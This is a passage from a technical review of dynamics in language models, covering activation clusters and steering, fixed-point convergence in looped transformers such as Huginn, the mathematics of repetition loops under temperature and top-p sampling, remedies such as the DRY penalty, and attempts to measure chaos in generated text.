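For each kind of concept, the researchers chose the layer at which the groups were farthest apart relative to their spread, which was layer 19 for programming languages, 18 for books and 27 for natural languages. This choice makes the clusters look as distinct as possible. The clusters also depend on the sample. English sentences from two datasets with different styles formed two clusters instead of one.

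To connect the clusters with dynamics, the researchers fitted a simple map that carries the activations from layer 0 to the chosen layer when applied repeatedly. They allowed only contracting maps, which always have a single attracting fixed point. A good fit therefore shows that a contracting map can approximate the change between the two layers, but not that the layers themselves act as contracting maps.

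Adding or subtracting these average activations changes what the model writes. Subtracting the average activation for toxic text at layer 16 while the model rewrote offensive sentences lowered a toxicity score from 72 to 38. Adding the average for another programming language at layer 19 made Llama translate code into that language without being instructed to. This kind of steering works only if later layers do not cancel the change. When it works, either the change moved the activations into another basin, or there was no basin and the later layers passed the change on.

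A simpler explanation for the clusters is that the outputs are similar. Answers to questions about the same fictional world share many words, so late layers are likely to give those questions similar vectors, whether or not a disturbed vector would return to its cluster. The existing evidence supports this explanation at least as well as it supports an attractor.

Researchers could test for attractors by pushing the activations for a question about Gandalf towards the *Star Wars* average by different amounts and following them through the remaining layers. If both averages are attractors, the activations should return after a small push and end near the *Star Wars* average after a large one, with a border between the two outcomes, like the border at zero in tanh(2h). The same test on an untrained model would show how much of any return comes from the architecture. The prompts should call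 for different next words, so that a return to the cluster is not simply a return to the same prediction.

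## Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times. Unlike the successive layers of an ordinary transformer, these passes all apply the same map when the input text is fixed, so fixed points, basins and Jacobians have their usual meaning. Researchers can run many more passes than the model used in training and check whether the state settles.

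### From equilibrium models to recurrent depth

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) takes this idea to its limit. It replaces a stack of layers with one block f and defines the network's output as the fixed point

z* = f(z*, x),

where x is the input. Repeating z → f(z, x) is one way to find z*, but any method for solving f(z, x) − z = 0 will do, and some need fewer steps. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that repetition reaches z* from every starting state if f is contractive. Without that condition there may be several fixed points or none that attract. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) therefore constrains the Jacobian during training, and cites a variant whose design guarantees a unique fixed point.

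The fixed point also reduces the memory needed for training. Take the map z → 0.5z + e, which settles at 2e. If e rises by 1, the fixed point rises by 2. Backpropagation through all the passes computes this change as the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which requires storing every pass. The fixed-point equation gives the same answer directly as 1/(1 − 0.5). For a whole network, the inverse of I − J replaces this fraction, where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point. Earlier passes contribute little to the sum, since the last eight account for 1.992 of the 2.

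Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied the idea to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It doesn't solve for a fixed point but simply repeats its block. Two entry layers P turn the text into an array of vectors e, a block R of four layers updates a state s that starts as random numbers, and two exit layers C turn the last state into predictions:

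e = P(text), s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), prediction = C(s_r).

With r = 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32, and backpropagation covered only the last eight. The training objective did not reward convergence. The trained model solved none of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with one pass and 35% or 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the scoring checked the answer's format.

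### Why the input returns at every pass

The block R receives e at every pass, which researchers call input injection. Without it, repeated passes through a contractive block would erase the text's influence on the state. For example, repeatedly applying the map x → 0.5x brings every starting value towards 0, whereas x → 0.5x + e converges to 2e, which depends on the input. With e = 3, a state that starts at 10 moves through 8, 7 and 6.5 towards 6, and with e = 5 it stays at 10.

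A Hopfield network takes the question as its starting state, so it needs a separate attractor for each answer. When a looped transformer receives the text at every step, the question is instead part of the map being iterated, so one attractor is enough, and it moves when the text changes. Geiping and colleagues compare this design to gradient descent, which also has to use the data at every step.

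Two early attempts to train Huginn failed in other ways. In the first, each pass made the tokens' states more alike until they were all the same, much as in the particle model of attention. For the second, Geiping and colleagues rescaled the token embeddings, rearranged the normalization steps and replaced the plain addition of e and s with a learned combination. The tokens became distinct again after a brief collapse, but the block learned to ignore the incoming state. Such a block reaches its fixed point after one pass, so the model predicted no better with 32 passes than with one. The successful run kept the rescaling and the learned combination, but returned to the first run's arrangement of normalization steps and used a lower learning rate.

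Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, connects injection to an older method for finding fixed points. The simplest form of injection adds the input u to the state before a block S, giving x → S(u + x). With z = (u + x)/2 and T(z) = S(2z), this becomes

z → ½u + ½T(z),

which is Halpern iteration, a method from 1967. The update is contractive as long as T stretches distances by less than a factor of 2. Pethick offers this as a possible reason why training through only the last few passes works. But T already contains a doubling, so the condition just means that the original block S is contractive. Plain addition makes the fixed point depend on the text, but it can't make an expanding block settle: x → 1.2(x + u) generally grows without limit.

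Averaging each pass's output with the input u can make a loop converge even when repeating the map T alone would not. For example, if T(x) = 1.2x, repeating T makes x grow, but x → ½u + ½T(x) settles at 1.25u. Pethick calls this a biased solution because it is not a fixed point of T, whose only fixed point is 0, and proposes lowering the weight of the input very slowly, as 1/ln(k + 3) at pass k. The state then approaches the fixed point of T closest to u, provided that T has a fixed point and never increases the distance between two states.

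### Four models over 128 passes

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models settle. They ran 256 GSM8K problems, each with its worked solution, through four looped models. Three had loops from the start, and the fourth, Retrofitted Llama, is an ordinary Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one.

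| Model | Entry, repeated and exit layers | Passes in training | Input injection | Over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Drifts |

For each layer and pass, they measured how far the residual stream was from its value after the same layer on pass 128. This distance must reach zero at pass 128 whether or not the model converges. For the map x → x + 1, which does not converge, it falls steadily from 127 to 0. In three of the models, the distance became small within a few passes and stayed small, which is evidence that they converge. Ouro kept drifting, even though its steps from one pass to the next also became small. Steps that shrink towards zero can still have a sum that grows without limit, as 1, ½, ⅓ and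 so on do.

A looped model that has reached a fixed point still changes its state within each pass. Suppose a block has two layers, x → 0.5x and x → x + 3. A full pass is x → 0.5x + 3, which has a fixed point at 6. Starting from 6, the first layer changes the state to 3 and the second returns it to 6. Blayney and colleagues prove that, for any number of layers, if the full pass has a fixed point, the state after each layer has one too, and a model at that point traces the same closed path on every pass.

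Attention settles along with the state, because the same weights receive nearly the same vectors on each pass. In Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, a single pass together with the entry and exit layers also resembled a complete ordinary transformer. How widely each layer spread its attention across tokens correlated with the same measure in a comparable model without loops, at 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama and 0.81 for Parcae. For Huginn the correlation was −0.24, so a model can settle without repeating the stages of an ordinary transformer.

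Ouro differs from the other three models in several ways. Blayney and colleagues tested two of these separately, input injection and the arrangement of normalization steps, in 12-layer models with random weights. Without input injection, none of the designs settled. With it, most did, but the design with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps remained unstable. In one design without injection, the vectors grew so long that each pass barely turned them, which made the design seem to settle when judged by direction alone.

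To explain the effect of injection, they write one pass as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + (nonlinear terms).

Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so its spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is 1, and the linear part preserves the previous state without decay. The measured radii were 0.48 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for two other converted models, and 0.24 for Huginn. Blayney and colleagues caution that the equation does not strictly apply to Huginn, which normalizes the residual stream itself. The radius of A also leaves out the nonlinear terms, which can change the outcome. For example, x → 0.5x + tanh(2x) has A = 0.5, but two attractors near ±2 and an unstable fixed point at 0.

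Blayney and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment on small Parcae models. They replaced A with a single number and trained a separate model for each of several values, using at most 16 passes. With a value of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes. With a value of 0.25, the model remained stable.

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) reports that networks with the same architecture, training objective and accuracy can have different dynamics depending on their initial weights, so accuracy did not show which dynamics a network had learned.

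### Orbits and drifts

Geiping and colleagues found that the states at some tokens in Huginn do not settle. In a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state at the token "3" orbited, and in another prompt the state at the token "wrong" drifted in one direction, which they call a slider. They suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic and that the model could use a slider to count passes. The same orbits, drifts and fixed points appeared from different random starting states. Restarting from another state is a strong disturbance, so this is better evidence for attraction than most studies of ordinary transformers provide.

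These patterns are rare. When Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set over 128 passes, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not settle. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots, the figure was 0.14%, and 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token. With padding of the same length, it was 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase. In Retrofitted Llama, the figure rounded to zero with every prompt.

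The exact numbers depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state on 90% of the passes. An orbit that stays within about 18 degrees of the final state would also count as settled, so small orbits may be more common than reported.

In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) examined whether such motion is useful. They studied two small looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, not language models. FPRM, from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), stops when its state stops changing, and HRM couples a fast module with a slow one. Near a correct solution, the slowest part of FPRM's motion flips from side to side at every step, while HRM's turns in a slow spiral.

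A slow oscillation can hold up everything it influences. Consider

u → −0.95u, e → 0.5e + u.

Without u, a displacement e of 1 falls below 0.01 in seven steps. If u also starts at 1, e does not stay below 0.01 until around step 83, because u keeps pushing it. Park and Rusch took states close to a solution, removed only the oscillating part and let the network continue. It settled earlier, by about as much as the Jacobian predicted, and its answer did not change. Without the oscillation, the median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

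The oscillation seems to matter earlier in the computation. When Park and Rusch started halving the flipping part of every update before FPRM's answer had stabilized, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% CI 0.6 to 13.1). Halving it only after the answer had stabilized had no effect. An equally strong change along a direction that did not oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (95% CI 0 to 2.8). Because the two intervals overlap, it is not certain that the oscillation plays a special role. It is also unclear whether these results apply to the orbits in Huginn.

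### What convergence is good for

If a token's state has settled, further passes are unnecessary. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop on each token once two successive passes gave nearly the same output probabilities. With this rule, Huginn scored 5.56 on MTBench, a test of conversation, compared with 5.63 with the full number of passes.

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured the saving in a much smaller model trained with eight passes on average. The median token had settled by the sixth pass, but about 10% were still changing at the eighth. Whitespace settled first and content words last. Stopping each token separately took an average of 4.94 passes, 38% fewer than eight, and matched the quality of all eight. A trained predictor of when to stop needed 7.99 passes. Logan estimates a speedup of at most about 1.5 times, but the test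 code still computed all the passes and so ran no faster. The result comes from a single training run.

Stopping the loop when changes become small can end it too soon if convergence is slow. The remaining distance equals the length of the last step if each step is half as long as the previous one, but it is 99 times that length if each step is 0.99 times as long as the previous one.

Convergence also saves memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that looped models normally store separate keys and values for every pass, so the cache grows with the number of passes. Geiping and colleagues limited Huginn's cache to four passes, overwriting the oldest entries, and the model scored 5.86 on MTBench, no worse than without this limit.

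Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, went further and kept only the keys and values from the last pass. A new token then attends to the final keys and values of earlier tokens in every pass, whereas in training it attends to ones that are still changing. This makes little difference to the result if the earlier tokens settle and the block is contractive. For example, repeatedly applying x → 0.5x + c converges to twice the final value of c, whether c has that value from the start or only approaches it.

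In their models with five passes, this cut the cache to a third of its size. Models trained with varying numbers of passes, which the training process learned to choose, lost at most 0.4 points on average across benchmarks. But a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was always trained with five passes, with backpropagation through all of them, fell from 50.6% to 21.2% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the settled state directly while the model reads a prompt. This made reading prompts of 8,000 tokens up to 1.79 times faster, but lowered the average benchmark score by 1.0 to 4.5 points.

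The third use is to run more passes than in training. Huang and colleagues took models trained with five passes and ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% if training had backpropagated through all five passes, but by at most 2% if it had backpropagated through only the last two. Truncating backpropagation, which researchers introduced to save memory, therefore also helps the model settle. With full backpropagation, the model can probably learn a sequence of states that gives the right output at exactly the fifth pass and goes wrong afterwards.

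More passes improve the answer only while the state is still changing. In Logan's model, the loss fell from 3.80 with one pass to 3.20 with eight, and was still 3.20 with 32. The state can take longer to settle on harder inputs. On a set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes with no worked examples in the prompt, and after about 32 passes with 25 to 50 examples.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue that a fair comparison for Huginn is an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters, because 32 passes multiply the training computation by about 32. Their own models, the larger of which has 20 billion parameters, apply each layer only twice before moving on to the next. Two applications give the state little chance to settle at a fixed point, so results about fixed points in Huginn may not apply to looped models of this kind.

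### When the settled answer is wrong

A looped transformer can reach a fixed point and still give a wrong answer. Huginn settles on almost every token of GSM8K but solves fewer than half of the problems. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, FPRM always stopped within the limit of 35,000 steps, but 8.9% of the completed grids were wrong. In some of these cases, the model may have reached a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong grid, like a spurious state of a Hopfield network. In others, the state may still have been moving, but slowly enough to pass the stopping test. This is more plausible because FPRM shrinks its steps to damp oscillations.

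Park and Rusch's network, QRR, lets part of its state rotate without affecting the answer, and its stopping test ignores this rotation. On the same Sudoku task, QRR stopped on 98.0% of the puzzles, and only 0.1% of those answers were wrong, so settling was a very reliable sign of a correct answer. Its overall accuracy was 97.9%, so nearly all its failures were puzzles on which it never stopped. QRR's advantage over FPRM almost disappeared on mazes with a single solution, where 1.5% of QRR's stops gave a wrong path, compared with 1.8% of FPRM's.

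## Repetition loops in generated text

A language model can get stuck writing the same phrase again and again until it reaches the length limit. This happens mostly at low sampling temperatures and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) drew wide attention to the problem. In its examples, a search for the most probable text ended in a loop, while unrestricted sampling produced text that was hard to understand.

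Loops are very common in small models. Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M continue 40 short prompts greedily for 320 tokens. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically with a period of about 22 tokens.

### Why repetition strengthens itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a transformer the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability of each token in the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even when the sentence was a random string of words. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. The rise was faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

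In a repetition loop, the model copies earlier text. For example, after "I love oranges. I love", the first sentence makes "oranges" more likely to come next. Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

Training data also affect looping. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that models loop more when their training text contains more repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model became ever more likely to continue any loop it had started. Without these examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

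With greedy decoding, a loop looks like a limit cycle only in its recent tokens, because every cycle adds another copy of the repeated text to the context. Farid compared the model's final hidden vector with the vector one period earlier. In GPT-2, the median difference fell from 51% of the vector's length in the first cycle to 1.3% in the twelfth. It then stayed near 1%, so the activations almost repeat but keep drifting as the context grows.

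### The probability of leaving a loop

As long as the text stays in the loop, we know the next context in advance and can compute its logits. Suppose the loop token's logit is higher than that of its only serious rival by a gap Δ. At temperature T, the probability of leaving the loop at this step is

e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)) ≈ e^(−Δ/T).

For Δ = 5, this is 0.7% at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 0.5. Farid points out that the rate of a chemical reaction depends on temperature in the same way, with an energy barrier in place of the gap.

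A loop offers a chance to leave at every token. At low temperature, the smallest gap dominates, and the probability of leaving during one cycle is about

r = m e^(−Δ/T),

where Δ is now the smallest gap in the cycle and m is the number of rivals with that gap. For example, take a loop of 20 tokens with one rival at each, where one gap is 5 and the other 19 are 10. At T = 1 the 19 larger gaps together contribute 11% of the escape probability, and at T = 0.5 less than 0.1%.

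This law follows from the way the sampler computes probabilities, so an experiment can only show where the approximation is good. Farid computed exact escape probabilities from all the logits and estimated the gap from how those probabilities changed with temperature. When the escape probability was below 1%, the estimate typically differed from the true gap by 6–7%.

### What happens as the gap grows

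The gap grows because each repetition makes the next more likely. In Farid's GPT-2 loops, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With only one competing token and a temperature of 0.5, the probability of leaving the loop at the step with the smallest gap would fall from 33% to 0.9% and then to 0.07%.

Whether the text must eventually leave the loop depends on how the gap keeps growing. If r_c is the probability of leaving during cycle c, the probability of never leaving is the product of 1 − r_c over all cycles, which is positive only if the sum of the r_c is finite.

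| Gap in cycle c | Escape probability per cycle | Can the loop last forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: Δ₁ + b(c − 1) | Shrinks by a constant factor each cycle | Yes, at any temperature |
| Logarithmic: Δ₁ + γ ln c | Falls as c^(−γ/T) | Only if T is below γ |
| Saturating at Δ∞ | Levels off above zero | No |

In the logarithmic case with γ = 1, the escape probability falls as 1/c² at T = 0.5. The sum 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … is finite, so the text may stay in the loop forever. At T = 1 the probability falls as 1/c. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the text eventually leaves the loop.

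The saturating curve fitted best in 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia-160M. The gaps levelled off at medians of 4.2 and 3.6 respectively, so most of these loops are metastable states. But Farid followed each loop for at most 320 tokens. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated sentences up to 200 times in eleven newer models. In most of these models, the typical log-odds of the next loop token, ln(q/(1 − q)) for probability q, were still rising slowly at the end. The gap may therefore keep growing slowly after it seems to have levelled off.

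If the gap has levelled off at Δ, we can calculate the temperature at which a text has an even chance of leaving within N cycles. The probability of staying for N cycles is (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−Nr) when r is small. Setting this to ½ gives N m e^(−Δ/T) = ln 2, and therefore

T ≈ Δ / ln(mN/ln 2).

With Δ = 6 and m = 1, T is about 1.2 for N = 100 and 0.63 for N = 10,000. At the same temperature, a loop that almost always lasts through a short text may therefore break in a long one.

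Considering only the most likely alternative token makes the estimated temperature too high, by a median of 37% in GPT-2 and 39% in Pythia-160M, because many less likely tokens can also break the loop. With all tokens included, the median temperature that gives GPT-2 even odds of leaving the loop fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. For the longer spans, Farid assumed that the last recorded cycle would repeat unchanged.

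The median gap in Pythia models rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion. The temperature that gave even odds of escaping the loop within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64.

### How top-p sampling can lock a loop

Many systems sample from only a subset of tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p. Suppose p = 0.9, the loop token has a probability of 0.89 and the next most probable token has 0.05. The sampler keeps both, and the text leaves the loop with a probability of 0.05/0.94, or about 5%. If the loop token's probability rises to 0.91, the sampler keeps only that token, and the text cannot leave the loop at this step.

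Chen and Wang call such a step locked. If every step of the loop stays locked in all later cycles, the text can never leave the loop. The loop is then an attractor in the projection onto recent tokens, even though the model still samples at a positive temperature.

Some programs apply the temperature after top-p, so it has no effect on locking. Others apply it first, and a lower temperature then makes locking easier. With p = 0.9 and T = 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is then enough for locking.

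Chen and Wang tested 150 repeated sentences and other passages on each of the eleven models. With truncation at p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions measured, compared with none without truncation.

Exact locking makes less difference in practice than this contrast suggests. When Chen and Wang asked models for structured output such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 59 of 360 texts with its recommended settings, and in 53 when sampling without truncation at the same temperature. In a text limited to 3,000 tokens, a near-zero probability of escaping a loop has almost the same effect as a probability of zero.

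### The temperatures between repetition and nonsense

Raising the temperature ends the loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Farid mapped the range between these failures by generating 200-token texts at twelve temperatures. A text counted as repetitive if it reused more four-token sequences than 95% of human passages. It counted as incoherent if a separate language model assigned it a lower probability than 90% of human passages.

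The share of coherent texts peaked at a temperature of 0.8, with 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia-160M, and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. For larger Pythia models, more than half of the texts were coherent from 0.7 to 0.9. The criteria for coherence measure repetition and surprise, so a text can meet them and still make no sense.

Some physicists describe the change between the two failures as a phase transition, like the one in which a heated magnet loses its magnetization. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated texts with Pythia-160M and replaced each word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts a proper noun later in the text.

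At a sampling temperature of T = 0.4, the correlation between two positions in the text levelled off above zero as the distance between them grew. At T = 1 it fell as a power of the distance, as in human language, and at T = 1.6 it fell faster. Below T ≈ 1, the sum of the correlations grew in proportion to the length of the text, but above T ≈ 1 it stopped growing as the text got longer.

A correlation that never fades with distance means that whole texts differ from one another in ways that persist. Suppose half of the texts repeat a sentence in which 20% of the words are proper nouns, and the other half repeat a sentence with none. Averaged over starting points in the cycle and over all distances within one cycle, the correlation is 0.5 × 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.01, however many cycles separate the positions. Loops can therefore produce a correlation that never fades, but so can any other lasting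 difference in content.

The number of distinct frequencies in the low-temperature texts' repetitions grew with the length of the text. Nakaishi and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary limit cycle. Both the repetition and the transition appeared only after about 100 training steps.

Other results make the case for a true phase transition weaker:

- Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, sampled from an artificial grammar whose exact next-token probabilities they could calculate. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, so a power law alone is not evidence of a critical temperature. But this grammar did not show the plateau that Nakaishi and colleagues found at low temperature, so it does not explain their whole result.

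- Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, found a change near T = 0.5 that also appeared in a model that picks words only by their overall frequency. They suggest calling it a gradual crossover. The temperatures of the changes they found also depended strongly on the prompt.

- Generation with a fixed context window is a finite Markov chain. If the model samples from all tokens, correlations must eventually fade exponentially at every positive temperature. The transition can therefore be sharp over the 1,024 positions that Nakaishi and colleagues measured, but not in the limit of infinitely long text.

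Nakaishi and colleagues also found that the model matches human text best near T = 1. Training fits the model's probabilities at T = 1, so it would produce this match even without a phase transition. Their data do show that the statistics of generated text change greatly around this temperature.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more chances to loop. Pipis and colleagues tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

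With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on responses written by QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities correctly, it would loop about as rarely. Harder problems caused more loops in most models. These results are compatible with the larger gaps in larger Pythia models, because a model can enter loops less often and still be less likely to leave them.

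Pipis and colleagues used the graph task to show two ways in which errors in learning can cause loops. In one version, the training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction with five exits, the model could not learn which exit was correct, so it split the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start, still at 0.3, was then the most probable action, so greedy decoding chose it repeatedly.

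In the other version, the examples took one of the five exits at random. The trained model slightly favoured some exits, mostly the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding kept trying the same wrong paths and reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% when sampling at the positive temperatures tested. Similarly, one of the real models made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again.

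Raising the temperature worked well in the second version, where the errors were small. In a variant of the first version that also explored wrong exits, the model still needed 67 steps on average at T = 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The higher temperature got the model out of the loop but did not correct its errors about which exit to take.

Reasoning models can also repeat the same reasoning in different words. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B 18 school mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model found the answer to 28% of them at T = 0.2, 61% at T = 0.6 and 22% at T = 1, though these percentages are uncertain with so few problems. None of the responses ended in an exact loop, but at T = 0.2 the model kept rechecking the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 responses ran out of tokens. The escape law doesn't cover this case because the context no longer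 follows a known sequence.

### Remedies

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the logits of tokens that have appeared. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with an upper limit may fail because the loop token's lead can outgrow it. With p = 0.9, a penalty of at most 2 only raises the probability at which locking is certain from 0.9 to 0.985. A penalty that keeps growing eventually outweighs the lead, as long as tokens not yet in the context keep some minimum probability.

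DRY, a penalty popular with people who run models on their own computers, grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, but it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. Lists and data records contain many of these marks, so the penalty stays small there. With the default settings, it cannot exceed 4.3 if the longest stretch between marks has six tokens, or 13.1 if it has eight. In a test with inserted colons, 61% of locked passages stayed locked under DRY when the stretches had six tokens, and 0.2% when they had eight.

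Chen and Wang added to DRY a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, the combination produced 34 loops, compared with 167 for DRY alone, and none ran to the length limit. DRY also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations often reuse expressions. Using only the new penalty restored the accuracy, but one text still looped to the limit. Penalties of this kind cannot distinguish harmful repetition from useful repetition. When users asked for verbatim repetition, success fell from above 90% to about 10%, both with DRY alone and with the combination.

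Farid tried to control the sampling instead, with three methods on GPT-2:

1. *Raising the temperature when a loop starts.* At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.

2. *Deleting the loop and sampling again from its first token.* At T = 0.5 this removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.

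3. *Adjusting the temperature after every token*, according to how repetitive and how surprising the recent text was. Depending on the setting, 21% to 83% of the texts were coherent. The best fixed temperature gave 82%, and Farid had tuned the controller on three of the 40 test prompts.

Farid concludes that these methods change the noise but leave the cause of the loop in the context. This conclusion fits the first method, which leaves the repeated text in place. It fits the second less well, because deleting the loop also removes the copies that reinforced it. A simpler explanation is that T = 0.5 is too low for this model, since most texts at that temperature are repetitive anyway.

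Training can weaken the reinforcement itself. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it unless each copy became less probable than the one before. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the graph task with five random exits, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to favour exits not yet tried. The model then never repeated an exit under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

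Another possibility is to change the model's internal state during generation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, did this in models that start from random vectors for a whole text and gradually remove the noise. At each step, the model receives its previous prediction as input. When they held the other conditions fixed and repeated the update, the average prediction approached a fixed point associated with repetitive text. This fixed point is closer to a classical attractor than a loop of tokens is.

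They estimated the direction that separates repetitive from less repetitive texts and subtracted it from the prediction at every step. The share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, with little change in grammar scores. But 74% of the texts were still more repetitive than 95% of human articles, compared with 90% of the texts before the correction. In a model that writes one token at a time, such a correction would also have to counteract the effect of repeated text already in the context.

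## Chaos and sensitivity to small changes in generation

Text generated by a language model can fall into a repetition loop, where it keeps returning to the same words. Changing one word of a prompt can also lead to a completely different answer. One such case doesn't show that the model is chaotic, because in a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially on average.

### Why sampled text is hard to test for chaos

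A Lyapunov exponent describes how fast an extremely small difference grows, but two texts are either identical or differ by at least one token. With greedy decoding and a fixed window, the text must also eventually become periodic, so strictly speaking it cannot be chaotic.

The growing context causes another problem. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, changed one token in the output of three small Pythia models and let them continue generating. The difference persisted in all 32 trials with each model, simply because generation never rewrites a token.

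Sampling also adds noise, which separates runs even in a stable system. In the system h → 0.5h + noise, two copies with separate noise stay apart, but if both receive the same noise, their difference halves at every step. To compare two runs of a language model, we therefore have to give them the same random numbers. Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B, and A has a probability of 0.60 in one run and 0.61 in the other. The sampler picks A if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. The runs pick different tokens in 1% of cases if they share the random number, and in 48% if they use separate ones.

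Vera Zúñiga compared two copies of a fixed-size ring of tokens, in which a model repeatedly redraws each token from its nearest neighbours. Both copies use the same random numbers, so they differ only if someone changes a token in one of them. The growth rate of the number of differing tokens serves as a Lyapunov exponent. In Pythia-410M, this rate rose from −0.02 after 256 training steps to +0.07 after 512, and later levelled off between 0.16 and 0.18.

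However, the exponent depends strongly on the setup. Changing the temperature and the number of neighbours gave values from 0.12 to 0.80, whereas the values for ten models differed by only about 0.05. The ring also showed a sharp phase transition near T = 0.44, but Vera Zúñiga later found that it was an artifact of the experiment. At very low temperature, the newline token filled most of the ring. Adding one start-of-text token to the input cut the share of the most common token from 74% to 24%.

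### Feeding back an average token

We can avoid discrete choices and sampling noise by not choosing a token at all. The program instead averages the embeddings of all tokens (the vectors that represent them at the input), weighted by their predicted probabilities, and feeds the average back:

F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T).

Here x is the current input vector, z(x) contains the logits, and the rows of E are the embeddings. The reasoning method Soft Thinking feeds back such averages to keep several continuations open.

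The smallest case has two tokens with embeddings +1 and −1, and no network between input and output. The logits are then x and −x, and the average embedding is

F(x) = tanh(x/T).

This is the one-unit network with weight 1/T. Above T = 1, every starting state converges to the equal mixture at x = 0. Below T = 1, the mixture settles in favor of the token that started with the larger share. For example, a mixture of 60% and 40% ends at 98% and 2% (x ≈ 0.96) if T = 0.5, and at 50% and 50% if T = 2.

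Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, derives the same kind of map for a real vocabulary. If the network passes on a mixture of two tokens without distortion, and has no overall bias towards one of them, the difference u between their shares changes as

u → tanh(Lu/2).

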